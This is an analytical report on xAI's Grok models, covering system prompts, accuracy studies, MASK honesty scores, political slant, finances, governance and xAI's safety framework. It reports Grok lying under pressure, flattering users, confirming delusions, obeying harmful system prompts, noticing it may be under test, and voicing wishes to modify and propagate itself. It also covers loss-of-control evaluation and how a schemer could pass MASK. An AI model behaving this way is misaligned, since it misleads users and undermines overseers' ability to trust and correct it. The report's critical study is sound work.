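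The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before a conversation, usually hidden from the user. xAI can rewrite it without retraining the model. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ways to audit models for ideological bias, reproduces a version that xAI wrote for Grok 4. It allowed Grok to ignore a user's attempt to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Musk's ideal therefore reached the model partly through a written instruction, in a list that also included information about subscription plans. Businesses that build on a model usually write their own system prompt, but according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company put a fixed reminder of its safety policy before theirs.

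xAI discloses little about how it trains Grok. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists the model's training methods and training data as undisclosed, and Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company no credit for explaining how it trains on user data. When Grok produces something strange, it is often hard for outsiders to tell whether the cause is its training, its instructions or something it found online.

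### Checking with the owner

The clearest case of Grok deferring to Musk came days after Grok 4 launched in July 2025. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, found that the model sometimes searched X, Musk's social network, for his opinions before answering questions about controversial topics, as Edwards (2025) reported in *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*. These searches, which were limited to Musk's own account, are better evidence than a suspicious answer would be.

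*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts* describes a model designed to challenge conventional wisdom, partly by weighing posts on X, including Musk's. A model trained that way might start looking up Musk's posts without anyone at xAI specifically telling it to. Either way, users who asked a supposedly truth-seeking AI for its view got one that it had first checked against the views of the company's owner.

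xAI responded by editing the system prompt. Willison (2025) recorded the changes, including one for what he called the "Hitler surname problem". In the MechaHitler episode earlier that month, Grok had also praised Hitler. The new text warned Grok that when users asked about its identity, behaviour or preferences, outside sources "cannot be trusted". It should avoid searching in such cases and "trust your own knowledge and values". Presumably Grok had been looking itself up and finding reports of the MechaHitler episode. xAI later added the words "even when asked". The edit may well have stopped the searches, but telling a model to trust its own values is only as good as the values it learned in training.

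Two other episodes from 2025 are harder to interpret. In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. In November, it called Musk a greater mind than Isaac Newton and a better role model than Jesus Christ. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn't Built on Stolen Land*, treats both as signs that Musk tampers with Grok, noting that Musk believes in the white genocide conspiracy theory. The May replies do look like interference, because an ordinary factual mistake would not keep surfacing in conversations about something else, but they don't show who interfered. The flattery is weaker evidence. xAI released Grok 4.1 that month, and it went along with users' mistaken suggestions more often than Grok 4 had, so some of the praise may have come from users who were fishing for it.

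Musk has also said openly what kind of answer he wants. On February 17, 2026, he posted that Grok 4.20 was "BASED" because it was the only AI that didn't equivocate when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok had answered no. An xAI spokesperson said the goal was to "pursue maximum truth", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*. In the screenshots Musk shared, ChatGPT's short answer was yes, and Landymore reports that Claude called the question contested and set out both sides.

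A flat yes or no is a poor sign of truthfulness here. Whether "stolen" is the right word for land taken through conquest, broken treaties and forced removal depends on law and morality as well as on what happened, and a careful speaker would probably say so. Landymore thinks the answer is obviously yes, which is about as unhedged as Grok's no. But when he asked Grok the question, he got a very different answer from the one Musk had boasted about. Either Musk doesn't fully control Grok's answers, or Grok had no consistent answer to begin with.

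### Accuracy

Independent studies mostly find Grok somewhat less accurate than its main rivals on politics. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of all answers about elections contained a factual error, compared with nearly 52 percent of Grok's, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. ChatGPT did worse than Grok on one measure, citing foreign state-owned media in 51 percent of its foreign policy answers, against Grok's 44 percent. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts. If that model has a left-wing bias, it may have graded Grok too harshly, though only a very strong bias would explain the whole gap in errors.

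The research organisation Just Facts used 100 questions designed to lure paid versions of the same four chatbots into accepting false claims. Some of the claims were popular on the right and others on the left. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują*, a Polish newspaper report, gives the results:

| Chatbot | Correct when the false claim came from the right | Correct when it came from the left | Valid sources |
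|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% | 57% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% | 49% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% | 32% |

These figures give some support to Musk's complaint about other chatbots. All three rivals accepted more left-wing falsehoods than right-wing ones, and Grok accepted the fewest left-wing ones. Grok accepted more right-wing falsehoods than left-wing ones, by 11 points, an imbalance about the same size as Claude's and smaller than ChatGPT's or Gemini's. If the two kinds of question were equally common, Grok was the least accurate overall, at about 79 percent compared with 84 to 86 percent for the others. Many of the web pages the chatbots cited did not exist or did not support the claim, and Grok did worst, with fewer than a third of its citations valid. The test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

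Grok does better at not making things up. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measured how often models admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer when they don't know. gu-log's blog post *Grok 4.20 Beta* reports that Grok 4.20 avoided inventing an answer 78 percent of the time, the best result the company had then recorded. In xAI's own tests, reported in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, 0.98 percent of Grok 4.5's answers contained unsupported or fabricated claims, against 1.14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.35 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5's successor did slightly worse, at 1.7 percent.

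xAI also reports that Grok has become much better at judging its own reliability. The company asked it very hard exam questions, had it state its confidence in each answer, and compared that confidence with how often it was right. The typical gap fell from 58 percentage points for Grok 4 to 19 for Grok 4.20. This is probably the measurement closest to the "acknowledged error" that Musk asked for when he launched xAI. A gap of 19 points still leaves Grok a poor guide to when it is wrong.

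These results are compatible with the bad ones, because a model can decline to answer a question about an obscure fact and still repeat a false story about an election that it found on X. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok about fake images and false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months, some of them after it had already published a correction. The count is not an error rate, but it suggests that chatbots are weak on new claims, which people on X often ask Grok to settle.

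### Honesty under pressure

Accuracy tests cannot show that a model is lying, since a false answer may be an honest mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 1,500 examples to distinguish lies from mistakes. Each test puts a model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, asks what it believes in a separate conversation without that pressure, and compares the answers. A model speaking for a company might, for example, deny a scandal that it describes correctly when asked directly. A table in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists kinds of pressure, including requests to make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, write disinformation, and defend a falsehood the model has already told.

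xAI defines the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. This measure is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "honesty", because a model can score well by dodging questions, and an answer does not count as a lie if the model has no stable belief on the subject.

*The MASK Benchmark* tested 30 models and found that they lied under pressure between 20 and 60 percent of the time, according to a summary of the paper. Telling the models to always be honest improved their honesty by only about 12 percent. Larger models knew more but were not more honest, which weakens the hope that an AI will become more truthful as it learns more.

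xAI adopted MASK for its own model cards and even made the score a condition for release. The published figures are these:

| Model | Date | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
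| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

Grok's truthfulness did not improve steadily over the first year. The figure for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, comes from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which also quotes xAI's defence that it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that honesty training reduces deception. That may be true compared with the same model without the training, but The Decoder pointed out in *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* that the deception rate still rose from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1. Grok 4.20 then improved substantially.

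Grok's dishonesty score fell from 27 percent to less than 1 percent, but xAI changed the grading in between. MASK-Rectified no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, because an actor speaking his lines isn't lying, and many MASK scenarios give the model a part to play. But it also excludes some of the deception the test was meant to catch. For example, a chatbot playing a company's spokesman could mislead a customer who might not realize it is playing a role. The model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 give only the new score, so they don't show how much of the fall came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading.

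On the new grading, the rate nearly tripled from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), though that would still be only about 19 lies per thousand questions, up from 7. xAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, and the announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), reports results for coding, office work and resistance to misuse but none for honesty. Musk said on November 10 that Grok 4.8 was still unreleased, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

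Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a related failing. One xAI test gives the model a question along with a wrong answer. Grok 4 switched to a wrong answer 7 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for Grok 4.1 when reasoning and 4 percent for Grok 4.20. Another xAI test takes a real question, such as what Grok thinks of UFO sightings, and adds either that the user believes in aliens or that the user doesn't. Grok 4.20 gave substantially different replies in about 35 percent of such pairs, almost the same as Grok 4. The model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 report sycophancy close to zero, but only on a version of the first test. Grok seems to have become much better at standing by facts than at keeping its opinions consistent.

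Grok 4.1 was also dangerous for some vulnerable users. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found it the most likely of the models they tested to confirm delusions, according to Mail.ru's *Нейросеть Илона Маска оказалась самой опасной для человека*, a Russian report of their study. It advised a user who complained that their reflection was wrong to drive an iron nail into the mirror and recite a psalm backwards. Grok 4.1 also did worse than Grok 4.20 in xAI's own tests, validating delusions in 8 percent of trials compared with 2 percent. Anthropic's tests still put Claude Opus 4.7 far ahead of Grok 4.20 on such behaviour, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), but Anthropic is a rival and, like xAI, was testing its own model.

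### Political slant

Grok leans right compared with other chatbots. In the Forum AI study, its biased answers mostly favoured the right, while its rivals' favoured the left. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from Sweden's 2026 election campaign and found that Grok's positions differed most from the others'. Grok was more favourable to deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and imprisoning children, though on average the other models also supported most of these measures. Grok opposed a third legal gender, which the others on average supported.

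None of this shows that Grok is wrong. Whether Sweden should recognise a third gender is a question of values, and the average of five rival chatbots is not a neutral position. But a consistent lean is hard to reconcile with the "non-partisan viewpoint" in Grok's own instructions. xAI tests for what it calls epistemic bias, which is when a model favours one side of a contentious issue or gives an opinion where it should stay neutral. Grok 4.5 did one or the other 20.4 percent of the time. xAI calls this bias "contained" in the Grok 4.5 model card and gives no figure for it in the Grok 4.6 card.

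The largest body of Grok's writing is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum more than it favours a party, moving the most conservative politicians further right and the most liberal further left.

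Koch and Posztos also found that Grokipedia showed no extra bias toward Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee spent money. That counts against the crudest theory, that Musk has his encyclopedia help his candidates, but it cannot rule out a general tilt toward his opinions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four AI models, including Grok, to judge the neutrality of articles about members of governments. It found Grokipedia favourable to most politicians, especially on the economic right, and less so to social liberals. Both studies rely on automated measures of slant, which have biases of their own, but they found a tilt in roughly this direction using quite different methods.

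### Consequences for the truth-seeking plan

Grok's record gives at best modest support to the first premise of Musk's plan, that developers can train an AI to seek the truth. Training has made Grok better calibrated and less likely to invent facts, so it can improve at least some habits of truthfulness. But other labs' models show similar habits without a founder who promises maximal truth-seeking. On politics, where Musk most wanted Grok to be different, its errors mainly lean in the opposite direction from those of other labs' models.

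xAI's tentative explanation for why Grok 4.20 lied less than Grok 4 is more worrying. The company says the newer model may lie less because it follows instructions better, but the same card reports that closer obedience to system prompts also made Grok easier to misuse. When a system prompt encouraged harmful behaviour, Grok 4.20 went along in 32 percent of trials, twice the rate for Grok 4. If obedience produces the honesty, Grok will be honest only as long as whoever writes its instructions wants it to be, whereas the character Musk hoped to give an AI would have to hold up even against its owner.

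Musk would also have to put up with an AI that disagreed with him. Landymore writes that Musk has repeatedly scolded Grok for citing mainstream news sources that contradicted his beliefs. Musk may sometimes have been right. But if xAI treats disagreement with Musk as a fault to correct in training, Grok will learn to agree with him, even if nobody intends that.

xAI has also asked Grok about something close to the curiosity that Musk hoped for. In one of its audits, testers asked Grok 4.20 what it would choose to do without any duties or constraints. It expressed a wish to explore the universe, and also to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and propagate itself. A chatbot's answer to a question like that is poor evidence of what it would do, since Grok has presumably read a great deal of science fiction and many interviews with Musk. Still, xAI's summary of the answers mentions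 no wish to look after people.

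## Who has paid for xAI, and who controls it now?

Musk could have paid for xAI himself for at least a few years, but he took outside money within a year. In May 2024 xAI raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion from investors including Valor Equity Partners, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal. It raised another $6 billion that December, when the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined, and $10 billion in the summer of 2025, half of it as debt. In the largest round, in January 2026, Valor, Fidelity, Nvidia, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and others put in $20 billion. Tesla bought $2 billion of the shares.

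Musk also arranged two mergers. In March 2025 xAI bought X in a deal that Musk said valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after its debts. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company entirely with its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion. Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) reports a value of $1.25 trillion for the whole group. SpaceX's prospectus for its later share offering, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), treats both purchases as deals between "entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

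That is a reason to be wary of the $250 billion valuation, which was about 78 times the combined 2025 revenue of xAI and X. But outside investors had reportedly invested at a similar valuation a month earlier, so Musk had some outside basis for the figure. The merger gave xAI's shareholders a fifth of a much larger company, and xAI gained access to the income from SpaceX's rockets and its satellite internet service, Starlink.

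### Losses

xAI badly needed that income. SpaceX reports results for its AI business as a whole, which includes Grok, the data centres and X, so nobody outside can separate xAI's own losses from those of the social network.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion loss | $7.7 billion |
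| April to June 2026 | About $2.5 billion | $1.3 billion loss | $15.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | $0.4 billion profit | $16.4 billion |

The first two rows come from the prospectus. For the second quarter, the loss comes from The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* and the capital spending from ICT Business' news digest *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe*. The second-quarter revenue is an estimate from onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026), a German report that AI revenue tripled between the second quarter and the third. The third-quarter profit also comes from onvista, and the other third-quarter figures come from CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

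In 2025 the division that runs Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the AI business lost about $6.4 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 the AI loss was twice the Starlink division's profit. Starlink customers were therefore helping to pay for Grok, though their money covered only part of the cost. At the end of March SpaceX owed $29.1 billion, including a $20 billion bridge loan (a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term financing) that it had arranged a month after buying xAI. The loan is due in September 2027 unless the lenders extend it.

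SpaceX then went public. It priced its shares at $135 on June 11, 2026, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). The banks that ran the sale used an option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Anthropic's offering in November set a record at $81 billion, even though SpaceX's total was higher, probably because the record compares sales before any extra shares.

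The prospectus warns buyers that the AI business is at an early stage and that its strategy "is still developing". It says SpaceX expects to spend heavily for years before its AI products and other new ventures make a profit, "which may never occur". Truth-seeking was Musk's safety plan, but the prospectus treats it as a selling point, listing a "Truth-Seeking AI Model Enhanced by Real-Time Data" among the company's commercial strengths, next to its rocket launches and satellite network.

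Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX's shares had dropped below the offering price by early August. They had recovered to $147.79 by October 20 and rose further after the third-quarter results, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion*. CNA says SpaceX expects capital spending to stay near its third-quarter level, but The Free Press Journal quotes a forecast from its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, about twice that level.

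### Colossus

Most of the money went into computers. xAI's first large data centre, Colossus, is in Memphis, Tennessee, and a second group of buildings, Colossus II, straddles the state line between Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi. According to the prospectus, xAI had the first 100,000 chips at Colossus running in 122 days. At Colossus II, the first 110,000 chips, which were newer and more powerful, took 91 days, and another 110,000 took 64 days. For comparison, Sutskever asked OpenAI's founders for 5,000 chips in 2017.

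SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison somewhat favours xAI, because the benchmark is for building on empty land, while xAI put Colossus in the shell of an existing factory. Still, few in the industry would dispute that xAI builds unusually fast. Its computing capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026, nearly three times as much as a year before, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*.

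xAI was able to move quickly partly because it generated its own power on site with gas turbines instead of waiting for the electricity grid. This led to a long dispute with nearby residents. South Memphis already had a lot of industrial pollution, and gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial photographs that it said showed 35 turbines at a site with no air permit. xAI said the turbines were temporary and that it did not need permits for turbines on site for less than a year. The charity, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, gave notice that it would sue. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, and a similar dispute followed over the turbines at Southaven.

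The prospectus says that SpaceX needs air permits for "permanent combustion equipment", including gas turbines, so it keeps the distinction between permanent and temporary equipment that xAI relied on in Memphis. It also says that SpaceX relies heavily on gas turbines and needs regulators to keep allowing them. In Memphis, xAI ran the turbines first and argued about the permits afterwards. The dispute has little to do with superintelligence, but it is a fair example of how xAI treats a rule that would slow it down.

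xAI does not own all of its chips. Three leases commit it to pay Valor about $20.2 billion over their lifetimes for computing equipment, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor's founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. xAI had paid Valor $885 million under the leases in 2025 and paid another $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. It also bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. A good deal of xAI's money has therefore gone to companies that Musk or his associates run. That does not make the prices unfair, but the people who agreed them were not strangers to each other.

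### Renting to rivals

Little of the jump in revenue in the table came from Grok. The AI business's revenue barely changed, from $813 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Then, in May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computers to Anthropic.

The agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips across Colossus and Colossus II. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a reduced fee in the first two months, and keeps all rights to its models and data. After three months, either side may end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter, which would be about half of the AI business's revenue from July to September. In the second quarter, a single unnamed customer supplied 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. Based on that figure, The Next Web thinks the customer was probably Anthropic.

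Google and Reflection AI, a younger AI company, also rent computers from SpaceX. CNA describes the resulting business as "closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's". But Gulf News reports that SpaceX credits its growth to more use of Grok by businesses and consumers, as well as to the new rental contracts and its purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. The prospectus had set out terms for buying Cursor with $60 billion of SpaceX shares.

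Grok does not seem to cover its costs. About 117 million people used its AI features in March 2026, but Musk said in November that xAI's Grok Bot cost too much to run for the revenue it brought in.

These contracts seem inconsistent with the reasons Musk gave for founding xAI. He presented the company as a "third option" to Google and OpenAI, but it now rents computers to Google. Soon after he testified about the dangers of AI built for profit, SpaceX agreed to supply one of the world's most commercially successful AI companies.

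Renting out computers gives xAI an income that does not depend on rushing out new versions of Grok, an advantage OpenAI lacked in 2019. SpaceX says it still has enough computers to train its own models, including Grok 5, and the short notice period lets it take back the rented ones. But SpaceX has increased its spending, whereas a lab that could be patient would presumably slow it.

### Military contracts

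The American government is another customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said during a visit to SpaceX that Grok would go onto the military's networks, including classified ones.

For xAI, $200 million is a small sum, about what Anthropic pays SpaceX in five days. The government's wider relationship with SpaceX matters more. Federal agencies provided roughly a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, mostly for launches and satellites, and SpaceX is the government's main launch provider. By joining SpaceX, xAI became part of a company that the government would find very hard to do without. That could make officials more reluctant to punish xAI for a safety failure. It could also give them more ways to pressure it, since the government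 can cancel contracts at will and bar a company from new ones.

### What the directors owe

Unlike xAI, its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors have a duty to weigh a public purpose. That duty is modest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. But both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation need only $2 million of stock between them to sue.

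SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation. Its directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company, and Texas law presumes that they have acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests. A shareholder who challenges them must disprove that presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. The mission statement in SpaceX's prospectus mentions a truth-seeking AI and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars", but it creates no duty that anyone can enforce.

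The same presumption would protect directors who chose caution. If Musk held back a dangerous version of Grok at great expense, a shareholder who sued over it would almost certainly lose. The law therefore allows SpaceX to put safety first, but requires it to consider safety only where an accident or a scandal would hurt the business.

Shareholders would also struggle to get a case started. To sue directors on the company's behalf, they must hold 3 percent of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Of SpaceX's directors and senior executives, only Musk and Gracias hold enough to sue alone, counting the shares held by Gracias's firm. Large funds could combine their holdings, but most small investors have no realistic way to take the board to court. SpaceX's bylaws also rule out class actions and jury trials, and they require disputes to go to a specialist business court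 in Texas or, if that court cannot hear them, usually to arbitration.

### What limits Musk

Musk kept 82 percent of SpaceX's votes after the share offering, according to The Daily Record, far more than the quarter he had expected to end up with at OpenAI. He has that many because most of his shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one. Before the offering, he held 85 percent of the votes and about half of all the shares, counting some that he will own outright only if the company meets certain targets.

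Musk's class of SpaceX shares elects a majority of the board by itself, and only its holders can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. Since he owns more than 90% of that class, nobody can dismiss him without his consent. SpaceX also uses an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder, so it needs neither a majority of independent directors nor independent committees to set pay and nominate directors. It still needs an independent audit committee, which reviews deals between the company and its insiders.

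The prospectus named eight directors, five of whom count as independent under stock exchange rules. This means they have no disqualifying financial ties to SpaceX, but they can still have a long history with Musk. Ira Ehrenpreis is also a director of Tesla, and Steve Jurvetson used to be one. Luke Nosek founded PayPal with Musk and sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it. Donald Harrison is a senior executive at Google, and Musk helped found OpenAI to counter Google's AI. The others are Musk, Gracias, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell and the venture capitalist Randy Glein. Several have invested in technology companies for many years, but none has made a career of AI research, so the board would probably depend on Musk and his staff to tell it whether a model was dangerous.

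All eleven people who founded xAI with Musk have left. Igor Babuschkin, who had led much of the engineering, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, among other things. The departures are weak evidence about xAI's safety, because researchers often leave AI companies and most of the founders did not accuse xAI of recklessness when they left. But xAI now has nobody with the standing to challenge Musk as his OpenAI co-founders did in 2017, when they told him he was asking for too much power. Those co-founders could do so because OpenAI needed them.

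The firmest limits come from outside the company. SpaceX's loan agreements restrict what it may do, and its lenders could demand early repayment if it broke them. It has no long-term contracts with the chip suppliers it depends on, so they could favour other customers. Anthropic could take away about half of the AI business's revenue with three months' notice. Securities law also applies to Musk personally. In March 2026 a jury found that he had violated it with two statements he made in 2022 while buying Twitter, a verdict he is challenging. As a listed company, SpaceX must at least publish accounts and risks that xAI used to keep private.

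All of these people can penalize Musk for a bad decision, but their reasons for doing so are mainly financial. A lender cares whether xAI can repay its debts, and a customer cares whether the computers work. Their interests would match the public's if an unsafe model threatened the company's income, as the lawsuits over Grok's sexual images might have done, but not if the model sold well. Regulators have begun to act on safety directly, but they can only enforce existing rules.

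Musk's control may soon extend further. He said in October 2026 that merging SpaceX with Tesla would be a good idea, and both companies have set up special committees of directors to consider it, according to The Free Press Journal. Such committees are supposed to bargain for the other shareholders when one person is on both sides of a deal. The bank Barclays expects SpaceX to be the buyer if a deal goes ahead, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. SpaceX's charter also leaves Musk free to own or run businesses that compete with it, so he could start another AI company.

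## What safety rules has xAI written, and has it followed them?

At a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to name the risks it would not accept and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below an acceptable level. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI was one of them, while several other signatories had not published one.

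xAI had only an unfinished draft ready for Paris. xAI's *2025.02.10 RMF Draft* (2025) contains a table of tests with "X%" where the limits should be and a suggested figure in brackets. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, the suggested limit was 15 percent. Expert virologists average 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, and the best AI models had already reached 35.4 percent. Presumably xAI meant the score after its safeguards had blocked dangerous answers, since otherwise the limit would have ruled out models already on sale. A second version ten days later, xAI's *2025.02.20 RMF Draft* (2025), still had the placeholders.

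xAI had given itself three months to finish the job. It missed that deadline, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported in May, and published the final framework on August 20.

### Two dangers and two numbers

The August framework (xAI, 2025) covers two kinds of danger. The first is malicious use, in which someone uses Grok to do great harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. For malicious use, xAI focuses on events that would kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion of damage. The second is loss of control, in which the people who run the AI can no longer control it.

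xAI names several tests for malicious use. Besides the virology test, it uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, a test of finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and 40 hacking challenges. For loss of control it names MASK, the test of whether a model lies under pressure, and a test of sycophancy. Only two measurements come with a limit:

- Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
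- Grok's dishonesty rate on MASK must be below 1 in 2.

xAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are the most developed. They aim to stop Grok from helping with the steps in making such a weapon that are hardest to manage without help, such as getting round controls on laboratory supplies or growing a virus in animal cells. xAI drew up the list of steps with outside specialists, including RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. AI filters check conversations for these topics and return a short refusal. For nuclear weapons, xAI relies on governments to guard the materials and secrets. For hacking, it relied on training Grok to refuse, because outside testers had found its models less capable at hacking than a human professional.

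The framework is vague about what happens when a model exceeds a limit. xAI calls the two numbers "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which should mean that it won't release a model over the limit. But xAI also writes that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risk found in testing. Its example of giving a model that is good at hacking to trusted defenders is reasonable, but xAI does not restrict the exception to such cases. In an emergency, xAI "may" contact the police, cut off accounts or temporarily shut a system down. The framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's original promise to pause.

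Musk's truth-seeking plan plays almost no part in xAI's safety rules. xAI does not test whether Grok is curious or whether it would want to keep humanity around. It trains Grok to refuse harmful requests and to follow a ranking of whose instructions take priority, much as other labs do. This approach is closer to the order-following AI that Scott Alexander preferred than to the one Musk described in 2023. Musk told a jury that AI could kill everyone, but xAI calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" in its framework.

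### A model over the limit

xAI exceeded its own limit within a week. On August 26 it published xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers a model for programmers and gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. MASK has about 1,000 questions, so the model lied on roughly 720 of them. The limit allows fewer than 500. xAI released the model anyway.

xAI's defence was that people would mostly use the model to write code. Yet in the same card, xAI acknowledges that customers can use it as a general-purpose chatbot, and gives this as the reason for running most of its usual tests. The card does not mention the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the framework makes no exception for a model's purpose. It also questions why programming should be excluded from loss-of-control risks. A program that writes and runs code can act on other computers, unlike a chatbot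 with no tools.

xAI's underlying point is not absurd. Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous knowledge and hacking that the company ran, and a weak model that lies is less dangerous than a strong one. That is a reason to write a different rule, for example one that applies only above a certain level of capability. xAI instead wrote an unconditional rule and then ignored it.

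### What a good score would show

Even a score of 10 percent on MASK would have been weak evidence that a model posed little risk of loss of control. MASK tests whether a model lies when someone else gives it a motive, but the main worry about loss of control is that an AI will have aims of its own and work against the people supervising it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* concludes that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

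MASK's scoring also detects only contradictions, so a model would pass if it hid the same thing with and without pressure, which is roughly what a competent schemer would do.

xAI concedes in the framework that a model might also behave well because it realises it is being tested. xAI later found that in 9 percent of audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned that it might be in a test, and added that the model could have noticed without mentioning it.

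xAI says in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it reduced lying by telling the model in its system prompt to be honest. Honesty that depends on an instruction would probably fail in a loss of control, because the AI would have stopped following instructions.

The 50 percent limit was also very easy to meet. Grok 4 was already under it on the day xAI published the limit, and Grok 4.1 later passed by one percentage point. A model that lies nearly half the time when pressed is hard to supervise, so a high score is a useful warning, but a model can stay under 50 percent and still lie often enough to be worrying.

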